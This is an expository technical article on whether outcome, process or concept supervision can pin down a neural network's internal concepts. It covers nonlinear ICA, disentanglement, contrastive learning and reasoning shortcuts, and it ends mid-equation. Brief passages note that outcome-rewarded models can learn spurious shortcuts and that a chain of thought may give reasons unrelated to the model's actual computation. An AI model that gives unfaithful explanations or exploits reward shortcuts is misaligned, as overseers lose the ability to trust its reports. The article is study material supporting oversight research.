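# When outcome supervision can and cannot pin down a model's internal concepts

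## What would it mean for training to fix a model's concepts?

A statistical model is identifiable if ideal data would determine its internal quantities as well as its predictions. Econometricians had formalized this idea by 1950, for models far simpler than today's. In deep learning, such analysis was uncommon before 2016, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma note in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020). It entered the field through nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent hidden factors from data in which they are mixed nonlinearly.

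In a neural network, the quantities of interest are usually the internal variables rather than the individual weights. To discuss them, it helps to divide the network into two parts. The representation, f, maps an input x to a list of numbers f(x), and the head maps those numbers to an output. In a language model, f(x) might be the few thousand numbers that the network computes from a passage just before its last layer, and the head turns them into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Latent factors are the unobserved variables assumed to have generated the data, such as the position and colour of an object in a photograph. A concept is a latent factor, or a property defined from several factors, that a representation may encode. Training fixes a model's concepts if every model that perfectly fits the training signal encodes the same ones. Whether this happens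 depends on what the training signal contains and on what counts as "the same".

### Outcome, process and concept supervision

Outcome supervision means training or judging a model only by its final outputs, using labels, rewards or verdicts on its answers. One example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A fixed rule compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or a compiler runs its program against test cases. A second reward depends only on the format, chiefly on whether the reasoning is between the right tags. For each question, the training procedure samples 16 responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A response that reaches the right number through a false step therefore gets the same reward as a sound one. This training raised the model's accuracy on the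 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, although the rewards did not specify how to reach the answers.

Process supervision grades the intermediate steps that a model writes or takes, and the reward becomes the sum of the step scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on single steps of mathematical solutions, and showed that step-level supervision can improve reasoning. Grading each step is attractive, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), because a single verdict on a long chain of reasoning does little to locate an error in the middle. But a written step is still an output, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues warn in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that a chain of thought may offer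 a plausible reason unrelated to the computation that produced the answer.

Concept supervision labels a model's internal concepts directly. Madsen and colleagues used it to train Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. An annotation system tagged more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts from a library of over 33,000. A layer between the network's main body and its head learned to predict these tags while the whole network learned to predict text. Guide Labs, the company behind the model, explains in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the tags apply to chunks of text, not single tokens. The model also has a set of unlabelled concepts, which capture whatever the library misses. So even with direct supervision, the labels leave part of the representation free, and they come from another trained model.

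### The definition

Let θ be all the parameters of a model, and p_θ the distribution that the model assigns to observable data. Under the strict textbook definition, the model is identifiable if p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′. Ordinary neural networks don't meet this definition, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the function.

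A usable definition has to weaken the equality by allowing the representations to differ by a transformation from a chosen class. The representation is identifiable up to that class if, whenever two models with representations f and f′ give the same observable distribution, some transformation h in the class satisfies f′(x) = h(f(x)) for every input x. Under outcome supervision, the observable distribution is only the probability of each output given each input.

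Some ambiguity always remains, because we can apply any invertible map m to the representation and have the head first apply the inverse of m, without changing any output. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) use the same argument for models that generate data from hidden factors, and conclude that such models are trivially non-identifiable without further restrictions.

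Restricting the head narrows things considerably. In the family that Roeder and colleagues study, which includes ordinary classifiers and GPT-style language models, the head stores a vector g(y) for each output y, and the score of y is the inner product f(x)·g(y). Multiply every f(x) by an invertible matrix A, and every g(y) by the inverse of A's transpose, and the scores stay put:

(A f(x)) · (A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x) · g(y).

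If the outputs vary enough, no simple head can compensate for a curved transformation of f. Requiring a simple head can therefore rule out curved distortions but not linear ones.

All of this is idealised, because "the same observable distribution" presupposes infinite data and training that reaches the best attainable loss. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) want to bring theory closer to practice, and in *Position* they list finite data, finite training time and initialisation among the things the theory mostly leaves out. The idealisation matters more for positive results than for negative ones. If infinite data cannot distinguish two concepts, a smaller sample of the same data cannot either, so when real training runs settle on one, the cause is something other than the data. A proof that training does fix a concept is a weaker guarantee in practice, because a real model may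 be some way from the optimum.

### From any invertible map to exact equality

The commonly used classes range from very permissive to very strict. In the table, the true factors are the pair (t, p), where t and p are the temperature and pressure of a gas, each measured from its average in units of its typical variation.

| Ambiguity that training leaves | A representation it permits | What survives | What goes |
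|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | (t + p³, p) | The information: a flexible enough decoder can recover t and p | Straight-line relations, distances, the meaning of single coordinates |
| Invertible linear map | (t + p, t + 2p) | Every weighted sum of the factors is still a weighted sum of the coordinates | Distances and angles, the meaning of single coordinates |
| Rotation | ((t + p)/√2, (p − t)/√2) | Distances and angles as well | The meaning of single coordinates |
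| Reordering with rescaling | (3p, −2t) | One coordinate for each factor | Order, units and signs, and with the units the relative distances |
| Exact equality | (t, p) | Everything | Nothing |

Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit rescales the temperature and also shifts its zero point, which most definitions allow too. The user only has to learn the new unit. But someone who needs the temperature t alone cannot get it from a coordinate that holds t + p.

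This is why Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, require a one-to-one correspondence between the true factors and the learned coordinates before they call a representation disentangled. Matching the factors up to a linear map is not enough, because the matrix might still "mix up" the variables. Moran and Aragam's definition is a little looser: each learned coordinate must be an invertible function of a single factor, so the logarithm of an absolute temperature would qualify. Rotation spoils single coordinates as thoroughly as a general linear map does. *σ-PCA* (2023), a study of linear models, ranks it as the worst of four ambiguities, the others being sign, scale and order.

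The rows do not nest perfectly, because rescaling stretches some distances relative to others, which a rotation never does. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, avoid this problem by allowing only reordering and changes of sign at this level. They do not expect to remove even these ambiguities, because there is no reasonable way to decide whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left.

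Restricting the model enough makes exact equality possible. In classical factor analysis, where each measurement is a weighted sum of hidden factors plus noise, statisticians have long forced the table of weights into a triangular shape, which only the trivial rotation preserves. Moran and Aragam explain that the first factor is then tied to whichever measurement comes first in the list, the second to a combination of the first two measurements, and so on. The answer is therefore unique partly because the statistician has imposed an order on the measurements.

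### Harmless for whom?

*ICE-BeeM* (2020) remarks, about identifiability in general, that a class of transformations is useful only if it is narrow enough to permit meaningful conclusions. How narrow it must be depends on what the representation is used for, since a symmetry is harmless if it changes the representation but preserves what that use requires.

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. If the weights w predict temperature from f(x), then the weights A⁻ᵀw predict it equally well from A f(x). A probe therefore still works as well after an invertible linear map, given enough labelled examples to find the new weights. Searching for similar cases by distance still works after a rotation, but it can fail after a general linear map.

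A person who reads or edits single coordinates needs each coordinate to hold only one factor. Suppose the representation is (t + p, t + 2p), where t is temperature and p is pressure. If an engineer takes the first coordinate for temperature and raises it by one unit while holding the second fixed, temperature goes up by two units and pressure goes down by one.

Language models may well be in this position. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives, from assumptions about how text arises, that next-token training makes a model's representations approximate a linear mixture of the log-probabilities, given the text, of concepts such as tense, plurality and sentiment. A probe for tense could then succeed even if no single coordinate represents tense. Its success also would not show that the model relies on tense because, as Madsen and colleagues stress, a probe shows only that information is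 decodable.

Reizinger and colleagues use colour as an example of equivalent descriptions. RGB values and HSV coordinates (hue, saturation, value) can describe the same image, and the conversion between them is nonlinear and mixes the coordinates. A program can paint pixels from either, but someone who wants to read hue from a single number needs HSV.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

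Two trained models can learn the same representation even if it doesn't match the true latent factors. Nelson and colleagues therefore separate two properties that earlier work tended to conflate. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training runs give the same representation. Structural identifiability means that the learned representation matches the true latent factors. In both cases, the match need only hold up to a harmless symmetry.

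Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If two runs each match the truth up to an allowed transformation, they also match each other up to an allowed transformation, because going from the first run to the truth and then to the second combines two allowed steps into another. The reverse implication fails, as Nelson and colleagues show with ordinary regression by fitting a straight line to data from a curve. Suppose, for example, that the true relation is y = x² plus noise, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Given ample data, every least-squares fit returns the line y = x − 1/6, so the runs all agree on the same wrong shape. At x = 2, the line gives about 1.83, while the true value is 4.

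In Nelson and colleagues' analysis, the runs share the straight line nearest to the true curve, which is a real fact about the world but not the one the analyst wanted. Similarly, agreement between networks is evidence that the data and the training method together determine the result, including any error that the method forces on every run. Agreement does not test the further assumption needed for structural identifiability, which is that the world really has underlying factors and produced the data from them in a way the model can express.

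Researchers use these terms differently. Moran and Aragam use "statistical identifiability" to mean recovery of the latent factors, as opposed to the causal relations among them, so their term covers much of what Nelson and colleagues call structural identifiability. Under either usage, Moran and Aragam's caution applies that identifiable factors need not be meaningful. For example, principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data, returns well-defined factors that often have no clear interpretation.

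### Why an overseer cares

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks relies on outcome rewards alone, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), and models trained that way can learn to exploit memorised patterns and spurious correlations unrelated to correct reasoning. A reasoning shortcut is a set of wrong concepts that still yields every correct label. It does no harm on the cases at hand but causes problems later.

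Suppose an overseer wants an alarm that sounds when the gas in a tank gets too hot, and trains a model on years of records, each with the correct verdict. The tank was sealed and rigid throughout, so pressure and temperature differed only by a change of scale. A model whose internal variable tracks pressure gives the right verdict on every record, and so does a model whose variable tracks temperature. More records from the sealed tank would not distinguish the two models, nor would an audit of their verdicts on those records. But if a valve later sticks open, the gas can be hot while the pressure is low, and only the model that tracks temperature will sound the alarm. An identifiability claim therefore holds only for the inputs that the data cover.

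## Why is unlabelled data not enough to recover the factors behind it?

The overseer of the gas tank had verdicts to train on, but in independent component analysis (ICA) the analyst has only measurements. The analyst cannot recover the latent factors behind them without strong assumptions. The usual remedy is to observe one more variable, such as a label.

### Linear mixing

Suppose two people talk in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices. Linear ICA treats the voices as independent sources s and the recordings as x = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix. The goal is to recover s from x alone. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this is possible if at most one source is Gaussian, meaning that its values follow a bell curve. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) restate the theorem in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent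 Component Analysis*, saying that the sources are identifiable up to their order and scale. Both ambiguities are harmless here, because the order of the speakers is arbitrary and a loud voice with a small weight makes the same recording as a quiet voice with a large one.

To see what goes wrong with Gaussian sources, take two independent standard normal variables s₁ and s₂ and rotate them through any angle φ:

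u₁ = s₁ cos φ − s₂ sin φ

u₂ = s₁ sin φ + s₂ cos φ

Each new variable has variance cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, and their covariance is cos φ sin φ − sin φ cos φ = 0. Since u₁ and u₂ are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so they are two independent standard normals, like the original sources. If R is the rotation matrix, then x = As = (AR⁻¹)u, so a model with sources u and mixing matrix AR⁻¹ fits the recordings exactly as well as the true model.

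Uniform sources don't have this problem. If s₁ and s₂ each range evenly from −1 to 1, their values fill a square, which a 45° rotation turns into a diamond. When u₁ reaches its maximum of √2, u₂ must be 0, so they are not independent and the analyst can reject the rotated solution. More generally, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. Comon's proof relies on this theorem, according to *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021).

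### Nonlinear mixing

A photograph is not a weighted sum of the positions and colours of the objects in it, so nonlinear ICA models the data x as f(s), where s is the set of underlying factors and f can be any smooth invertible function. Assuming that the factors are independent is then far too weak to identify them, as a construction by Georges Darmois from the early 1950s shows.

Take the heights and weights of a large number of children. First replace each child's height by its percentile, the share of children who are no taller. Percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of heights. Then replace each child's weight by its percentile among children of the same height. These percentiles also spread evenly between 0 and 1 within every height group, so a child's height gives no clue to the second number. For any number of continuous measurements, the recipe is

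y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)

y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

y₃ = P(X₃ ≤ x₃ | X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂)

and so on. The results are independent uniform variables, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains, and they contain everything needed to reconstruct the data. They could therefore pass for the factors behind it. But the percentiles need not correspond to anything that makes children grow, such as diet or genes, and an analyst who started with weight would get a different pair.

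Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that a set of independent components always exists and is far from unique. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes their proof as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which builds perpendicular vectors one at a time by removing from each new vector whatever it shares with the earlier ones. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call the consequence absurd, because any observed variable could be one of the sources if independence were the only test. Requiring non-Gaussian sources no longer helps, because a further transformation of each coordinate can give it any distribution.

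Even knowing the exact distribution of the factors would not be enough to recover them. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) adapts an example from the 1999 paper, in which two factors evenly fill a square from −1 to 1. Points more than 0.9 from the centre stay where they are, and the rest rotate about the centre, with points closer to it turning further. In the 2022 illustration, a point at distance 0.45 turns by about 93° and a point near the centre by about 186°. Each point stays on its own circle, so the square remains evenly filled and the coordinates remain independent. But the two factors have almost swapped coordinates at distance 0.45 and have not moved at all in the corners, so no reordering or rescaling of the coordinates can recover them.

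### Twelve thousand attempts at disentanglement

In the late 2010s many researchers nevertheless tried to extract factors from unlabelled images, mostly with variational autoencoders (VAEs). In a VAE, an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. A penalty pushes the numbers towards a simple distribution with independent coordinates. Researchers developed several variants that strengthened or reshaped this penalty, hoping that each coordinate would hold one factor.

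Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that images alone are not enough to recover the factors behind them. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution of such factors unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. A decoder can undo such a map, so the true factors and the scrambled ones can produce the same images. A method trained only on images therefore cannot distinguish the two sets, and its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

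We can build such a map using the Gaussian rotation. We convert each factor to its percentile, and each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable. We then apply a rotation that mixes all the coordinates, and reverse the two conversions. So when the mixing can be nonlinear, the problem with Gaussian sources applies to sources of every kind.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained six VAE variants on seven sets of simple images, such as shapes and cars, whose factors were known. They gave every model the same network architecture, tried six strengths of the penalty, and repeated each combination with 50 random seeds. This produced more than 12,000 models, which they scored on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained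 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. In many cases, differences between seeds were large enough for a model with a bad setting to outscore one with a good setting.

Computing the scores requires the true factors, which a practitioner with unlabelled data does not have. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested ways to pick a good model without them. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, were not consistently related to disentanglement. Reusing settings that had done well before helped little once the data changed. These settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data and measure. Compared with about 50% expected by chance, they did so 59.3% of the time on randomly drawn data, and 54.9% when the measure was also drawn at random.

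Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation*, an extended study with over 14,000 models and an eighth data set. These were toy images, and the theorem leaves open the possibility that real data have structure a suitable inductive bias could exploit. But the seed also matters for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting concepts from a trained network's activations. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that these can return very different concepts when trained on the same data with different seeds.

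### A variable that shifts the factors

Squires and Ravikumar also give a general account of what a remedy must do. A rival solution transforms the factors and adjusts the mixing to compensate. It is possible only if the model allows both the distribution of the transformed factors and the adjusted mixing function. The model is identifiable if only harmless symmetries meet both conditions. In linear ICA, the limit on the mixing rules out curved transformations, and independence rules out nearly all the others. With arbitrary mixing, independence is the only constraint, and it is not enough. A remedy can restrict the mixing to a smaller class of functions, such as those that preserve angles, or place stronger requirements on the factors' distribution.

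Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, demanded more of the distribution, and obtained what they describe as the first rigorous and general identifiability result for nonlinear ICA. Their method cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to guess which segment each data point came from. The factors must stay independent, but their distributions must change from one segment to the next, as when speakers grow louder or quieter. Let h(x) be the network's last hidden layer, and p_τ the density of the data in segment τ. If the segments have equal length, a perfect classifier's score for segment τ, relative to segment 1, is the logarithm of p_τ(x)/p₁(x). The unknown mixing function stretches and squeezes space in the same way in every segment, so its contribution cancels in this ratio, which leaves

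w_τ · h(x) + b_τ = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) + a constant.

Here w_τ and b_τ are the classifier's weights and offset for the segment, λᵢ(τ) describes how source i behaves in that segment, and q is a fixed function. For a Gaussian source with changing loudness, q(s) is −s²/2.

With two such sources, if only the first source's loudness changes between segments 1 and 2, the classifier has to compute s₁² to tell them apart. If only the second source's loudness changes between segments 1 and 3, the classifier also has to compute s₂². But if the sources are always equally loud and change together, the classifier needs only s₁² + s₂², which any rotation preserves. The theorem therefore requires the sources to vary independently enough across segments, and n sources need at least n + 1 segments. Requirements that the data vary in enough independent directions are called diversity conditions. When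 this one holds, h(x) is an invertible linear map of the values q(sᵢ), and ordinary linear ICA can remove the linear map. The order and scale of the components remain undetermined, as does the effect of q, which typically resembles squaring or taking absolute values.

In simulations with 20 sources, recovery improved with more segments and got worse as the mixing became more nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Morioka also tried the method on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine volunteers. They trained the network on recordings made at rest, using only time segments as labels. A simple classifier then used the network's features to identify whether a volunteer was resting or was hearing, seeing or feeling something. It performed better with these features than with features from the other methods they tried.

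Time is only one option. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner allow any observed auxiliary variable u, including a class label, the recent past of a time series, or the soundtrack that accompanies an image. Their network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled. The main assumption is that the factors are independent once u is known:

log p(s | u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ, u).

The factors can still be correlated overall. For instance, temperature and hours of daylight rise and fall together over a year, but if u is the season, they only have to be independent within each season. For n factors, u must take at least 2n + 1 values that affect the factors' distributions in sufficiently different ways. The method then recovers the factors, though possibly in a different order and with each one transformed by an invertible function of that factor alone.

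Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built the same idea into a variational autoencoder, the identifiable VAE (iVAE). Its assumed distribution for the factors depends on u through k functions of each factor, where k is 1 if u changes only the variance and 2 if it changes both mean and variance. For n factors, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u whose effects are linearly independent, so ten factors with changing means and variances need 21. In general, this identifies the k functions of each factor up to an invertible linear map across all of them. Under mild further conditions, that map is only a reordering, so each factor is again identified up to an invertible function.

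An exception occurs when the factors are Gaussian and u shifts only their means. Each class is then a round cloud of points in factor space. Rotating all the clouds together moves their centres but leaves them round, so the rotation ambiguity remains however many classes there are.

In a simulation with five factors and 40 segments, the iVAE's estimates had a mean correlation above 95% with the true factors, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement did not recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed that the theorem covers discrete observations, but they withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that the claim may still be true.

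They also made time-contrastive learning fail by making one observed variable's mean differ so much between segments that this variable alone was enough to identify the segment. The classifier became highly accurate without separating the sources. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a classifier that reproduces the exact probability of every segment. Picking the right segment requires much less, so high accuracy on the labels is poor evidence that a network has found the factors.

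### Pairs of views instead of labels

In contrastive learning, the auxiliary variable is a second view of the same thing. The network is trained on pairs of related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and learns to give them similar representations and unrelated inputs dissimilar ones. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) that a standard version of this training recovers the latent factors up to a rotation or reflection, under specific assumptions about how the pairs are generated. The factors z must be spread evenly over a sphere, and the second view's factors z̃ must have a probability density, given z, proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), where κ sets how tightly z̃ clusters around z.

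The proof has three steps. First, with unlimited unrelated examples, the training loss measures the mismatch between this true distribution and the one implied by the network, which is proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ). Here h(z) is the representation as a function of the true factors, and τ is a constant in the loss. Second, a network that minimises the loss matches the two distributions, so it reproduces every inner product z·z̃ up to a constant. Third, a map that preserves all inner products on a sphere can only be a rotation or reflection, apart from scale. If the factors fill a box instead, and the similarity measure singles out the axes, the factors are recovered up to order, sign and scale.

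Zimmermann and colleagues then tested violations of their assumptions in simulations with ten factors. A linear readout of the representation still explained at least 98% of the variance in the factors in all the mismatched settings they tabulate. But when both the shape of the space and the distribution of pairs were wrong, the mean correlation between individual coordinates and factors fell to 44%, no better than the 47% for the raw observations. Even linear recovery broke down when the factors were more tightly concentrated overall than within related pairs, because related and unrelated inputs then looked alike.

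Newer systems don't use unrelated examples. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns representations in which one view, or one moment of a video, predicts another, without reconstructing the pixels. The LeJEPA variant pulls the representations of related views together while forcing the overall distribution of representations to be Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that if the true factors are independent standard normals that drift randomly between views, the best representation is exactly a rotation or reflection of them. Any nonlinearity in the representation makes the views agree less, because nonlinear features are harder to predict from one view to another. If a factor has correlation 0.9 between views, its purely quadratic part has correlation 0.9² = 0.81 and its purely cubic part has correlation 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

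They also proved conversely that, among worlds with independent factors, a stable distribution over time and additive noise, only Gaussian factors allow this guarantee of linear recovery. LeJEPA's guarantee therefore requires the same distribution that makes linear ICA fail, and it still leaves the rotation unresolved.

In simulations that met the assumptions, recovery was almost perfect with up to 1,024 factors. Recovery was weaker in a test on images of a simulated two-jointed robot arm. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian process of the theorem, a linear map accounted for 95% of the variance at the highest correlation between views. When the arm made goal-directed movements instead, a linear function of the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the representation. This suggests that an agent's ordinary behaviour can be poor data for learning the state of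 its world, but the goal-directed movements broke several assumptions at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of non-Gaussian factors.

### Which assumptions can anyone check?

If the mixing is linear, observations can provide evidence about whether the factors are Gaussian, because a weighted sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if every variable in it is. Klindt and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic, in the linear case, when they concede that observations alone cannot reveal whether real factors are Gaussian and that the non-Gaussianity assumed in classical ICA is no easier to verify. Observations can also contradict the whole model of linearly mixed independent factors, if no set of weighted sums is independent. This test is worthless when the mixing is arbitrary, because Darmois's percentiles produce independent outputs from any continuous data.

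An auxiliary variable makes the assumptions easier to test. If a good classifier cannot guess the segment better than chance, the factors are probably not shifting enough to be useful. It is also harder for the wrong factors to look independent, because a single unmixing function has to make them independent in every segment. An analyst can also estimate the number of independent directions in which the data shift. But judging whether that number is large enough requires knowing how many factors there are, and a factor that u never affects would not show up in the count. The LeJEPA theorem likewise assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as the world has factors, and Klindt and colleagues leave open what happens when the two numbers differ.

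Some assumptions are hard even to interpret. Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan claimed in a theorem that factors are identifiable if the range of each does not depend on the others. Ghosh and colleagues devised their twisted square as a counterexample. Wang and Jordan responded by adding an assumption about how two candidate representations relate. Ghosh and colleagues replied that it was unclear what this assumption implied about how the data are generated, or how far anyone could test it.

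Nearly all the scores above come from simulations because measuring recovery directly requires knowing the true factors. Zimmermann and colleagues note that nobody has access to the true factors of natural images, so they rendered artificial images whose factors they knew.

Even a model that fits every observed value of u may fail at a new one. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) show when two models that agree on the observed conditions also agree on unseen ones. They take the difference between the log-density of the concepts under each condition and under a reference condition, much as the segment classifier does for the data. If two models agree on the observed conditions, some transformation of the concepts makes these differences match across the two models. The models agree on a new condition exactly when the same transformation makes the differences match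 there too. Data from the observed conditions cannot guarantee this without further assumptions about how conditions affect concepts.

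## How can a model be right on every input and still have different or wrong concepts?

In nonlinear ICA, a label helps identify the factors behind the data because it shifts their distribution. In ordinary supervised learning, the label is instead the target that the network predicts from the input. Each prediction depends on both the representation and the head, so checking predictions against labels tests only the two in combination.

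### One predictor, many representations

Let f be the representation, β the head, and β(f(x)) the predictor, meaning the overall map from inputs to outputs. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, asks which properties of f someone could work out from the predictor alone. The answer depends on which pairs (f, β) count as admissible. A property is identifiable from the predictor exactly when all admissible pairs with that predictor agree on it:

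if β(f(x)) = β′(f′(x)) for every input x, then f and f′ both have the property or both lack it.

The proof is short. If two pairs with the same predictor differ in the property, no number of queries to the predictor can show which pair the model uses. If all pairs with that predictor share the same value of the property, any one of them is enough to determine it. The hard part is finding out which properties meet this second condition.

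Many fail because of a simple construction. Take any pair (f, β) and any quantity q(x) that can be computed from the input. Append q(x) to the representation, and let the new head ignore it:

f_q(x) = (f(x), q(x)), β_q(u, v) = β(u).

The predictor stays the same on every possible input, even those unlike the training data. But the representation may now be larger than necessary, change when the image is mirrored, or contain a person's age where it previously did not. If the class of admissible models allows such additions, we cannot tell from the predictor whether a representation is compact, ignores irrelevant detail, or encodes a particular attribute.

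Sevetlidis carried out the construction on trained image classifiers. For OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in several styles, Sevetlidis appended the image's style to the representation. A simple classifier could then read the style from the representation with 100% accuracy, up from 66.7%, although none of the image classifier's predictions had changed. The algebra guarantees this result, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it.

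The guarantee holds again if the head is injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different values of the representation. If mirroring an image never changes the output of a model with an injective head, it never changes the representation either. An auditor could then establish this property of the representation by testing outputs. But an injective head also prevents the representation from holding any distinction that the output lacks. If the output is only "stop" or "go", the representation can have at most two values, which is too few to encode separate concepts of pedestrians and traffic lights.

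Sevetlidis also looked at how the training method affects which representation a model learns in practice. He used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds labeled as waterbirds or landbirds, with water or land in the background. He compared ordinary training with four methods that constrain the representation, using the same pretrained network and ten random seeds for each. For every seed, he picked the version of each constrained method whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to those of ordinary training.

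Test accuracy was 87.7% for ordinary training and between 88.3% and 89.0% for the other methods, but the representations differed much more. Their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in use, was 35.7 for ordinary training but only 1.9 and 1.8 for two methods that pass the representation through a bottleneck. Even these very narrow representations kept most of the information about the background. A linear classifier could identify the background from them with 82.1% and 85.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 88.7% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing.

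These models had similar scores but were not the same predictor, so the experiment supports a weaker claim than the theorem. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20% of them. In 2022 D'Amour and colleagues used the term "underspecification" for training procedures that can return many predictors that perform similarly on familiar data but behave differently in deployment. The two gas alarms, one tracking temperature and the other pressure, are an example. Testing on more varied inputs can distinguish such predictors, but it can't distinguish two representations that produce the same output on every input.

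### Why a known rule can leave the concepts open

An obvious response is to fix the head in advance, as neuro-symbolic predictors do. A neural network, called the concept extractor, detects concepts such as "pedestrian" in an image, and a fixed logical rule derives the label from them. Developers usually train the extractor on labels alone, because labelling every concept is expensive. They may expect each concept to match its name, since the rule uses it that way.

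Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) use a driving example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* to explain why this can fail. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. Each scene is a pair (pedestrian, red light), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. A consistent extractor maps each of the four true pairs to one learned pair, called its reading. There are 4⁴ = 256 such maps, and the question is how many of them give the correct label for every scene.

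| True scene | Correct label | Readings that give the right label | Readings that also fit a second task, about pedestrians only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | stop | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | stop | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | stop | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| Number of maps | | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

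Only one of the 27 maps is correct, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. One maps every pedestrian to a red light. Another always swaps the two concepts. In other settings a swap would count as a harmless reordering, but here the rule attaches a name to each position, so anyone who relies on the names will be misled.

The count assumes that the training data contain all four kinds of scene and no wrong labels, so more data of the same kind would not change it. The ambiguity comes from the rule, which gives three different concept pairs the same label. In general, a group of M concept vectors that share a label multiplies the number of maps by M^M. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. If the only labels are stop and go, at least 512 of those combinations must share a label, and that group alone contributes a factor of at least 512⁵¹².

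*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the rule as a set of constraints, examines whether exactly one mapping satisfies them, and traces shortcuts to symmetries among the constraints. Suppose the label is the difference between two digits from 0 to 3, modulo 4. An extractor that reads every digit as one higher, with 3 becoming 0, still gets every label right.

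*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training actually finds shortcuts when they exist. It used two tasks, with every combination of concepts in the training data. In one, the network received three bits and the label was their parity. In the other, the label was the sum of two handwritten digits. The experiments covered three neuro-symbolic methods, and the analysis included only runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of these runs had learned a shortcut on the parity task, as had between 83% and 100% on the addition task, depending on the method.

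### Ways to narrow the choice

Another task can help if it separates concepts that the original task treats alike. Suppose the same extractor must also serve an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. Together, the two tasks leave four possible maps (last column of the table). The pedestrian concept is correct in all four, and the red-light concept is correct when no pedestrian is present. When a pedestrian is present, neither task depends on the light, so the red-light concept can take any value.

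Separate extractors do better in this example. Let one network see only the part of the image with the road, and another only the part with the traffic light. The learned pair is then (a(p), b(r)), where p and r are the true values, and the rule requires

a(p) or b(r) = p or r

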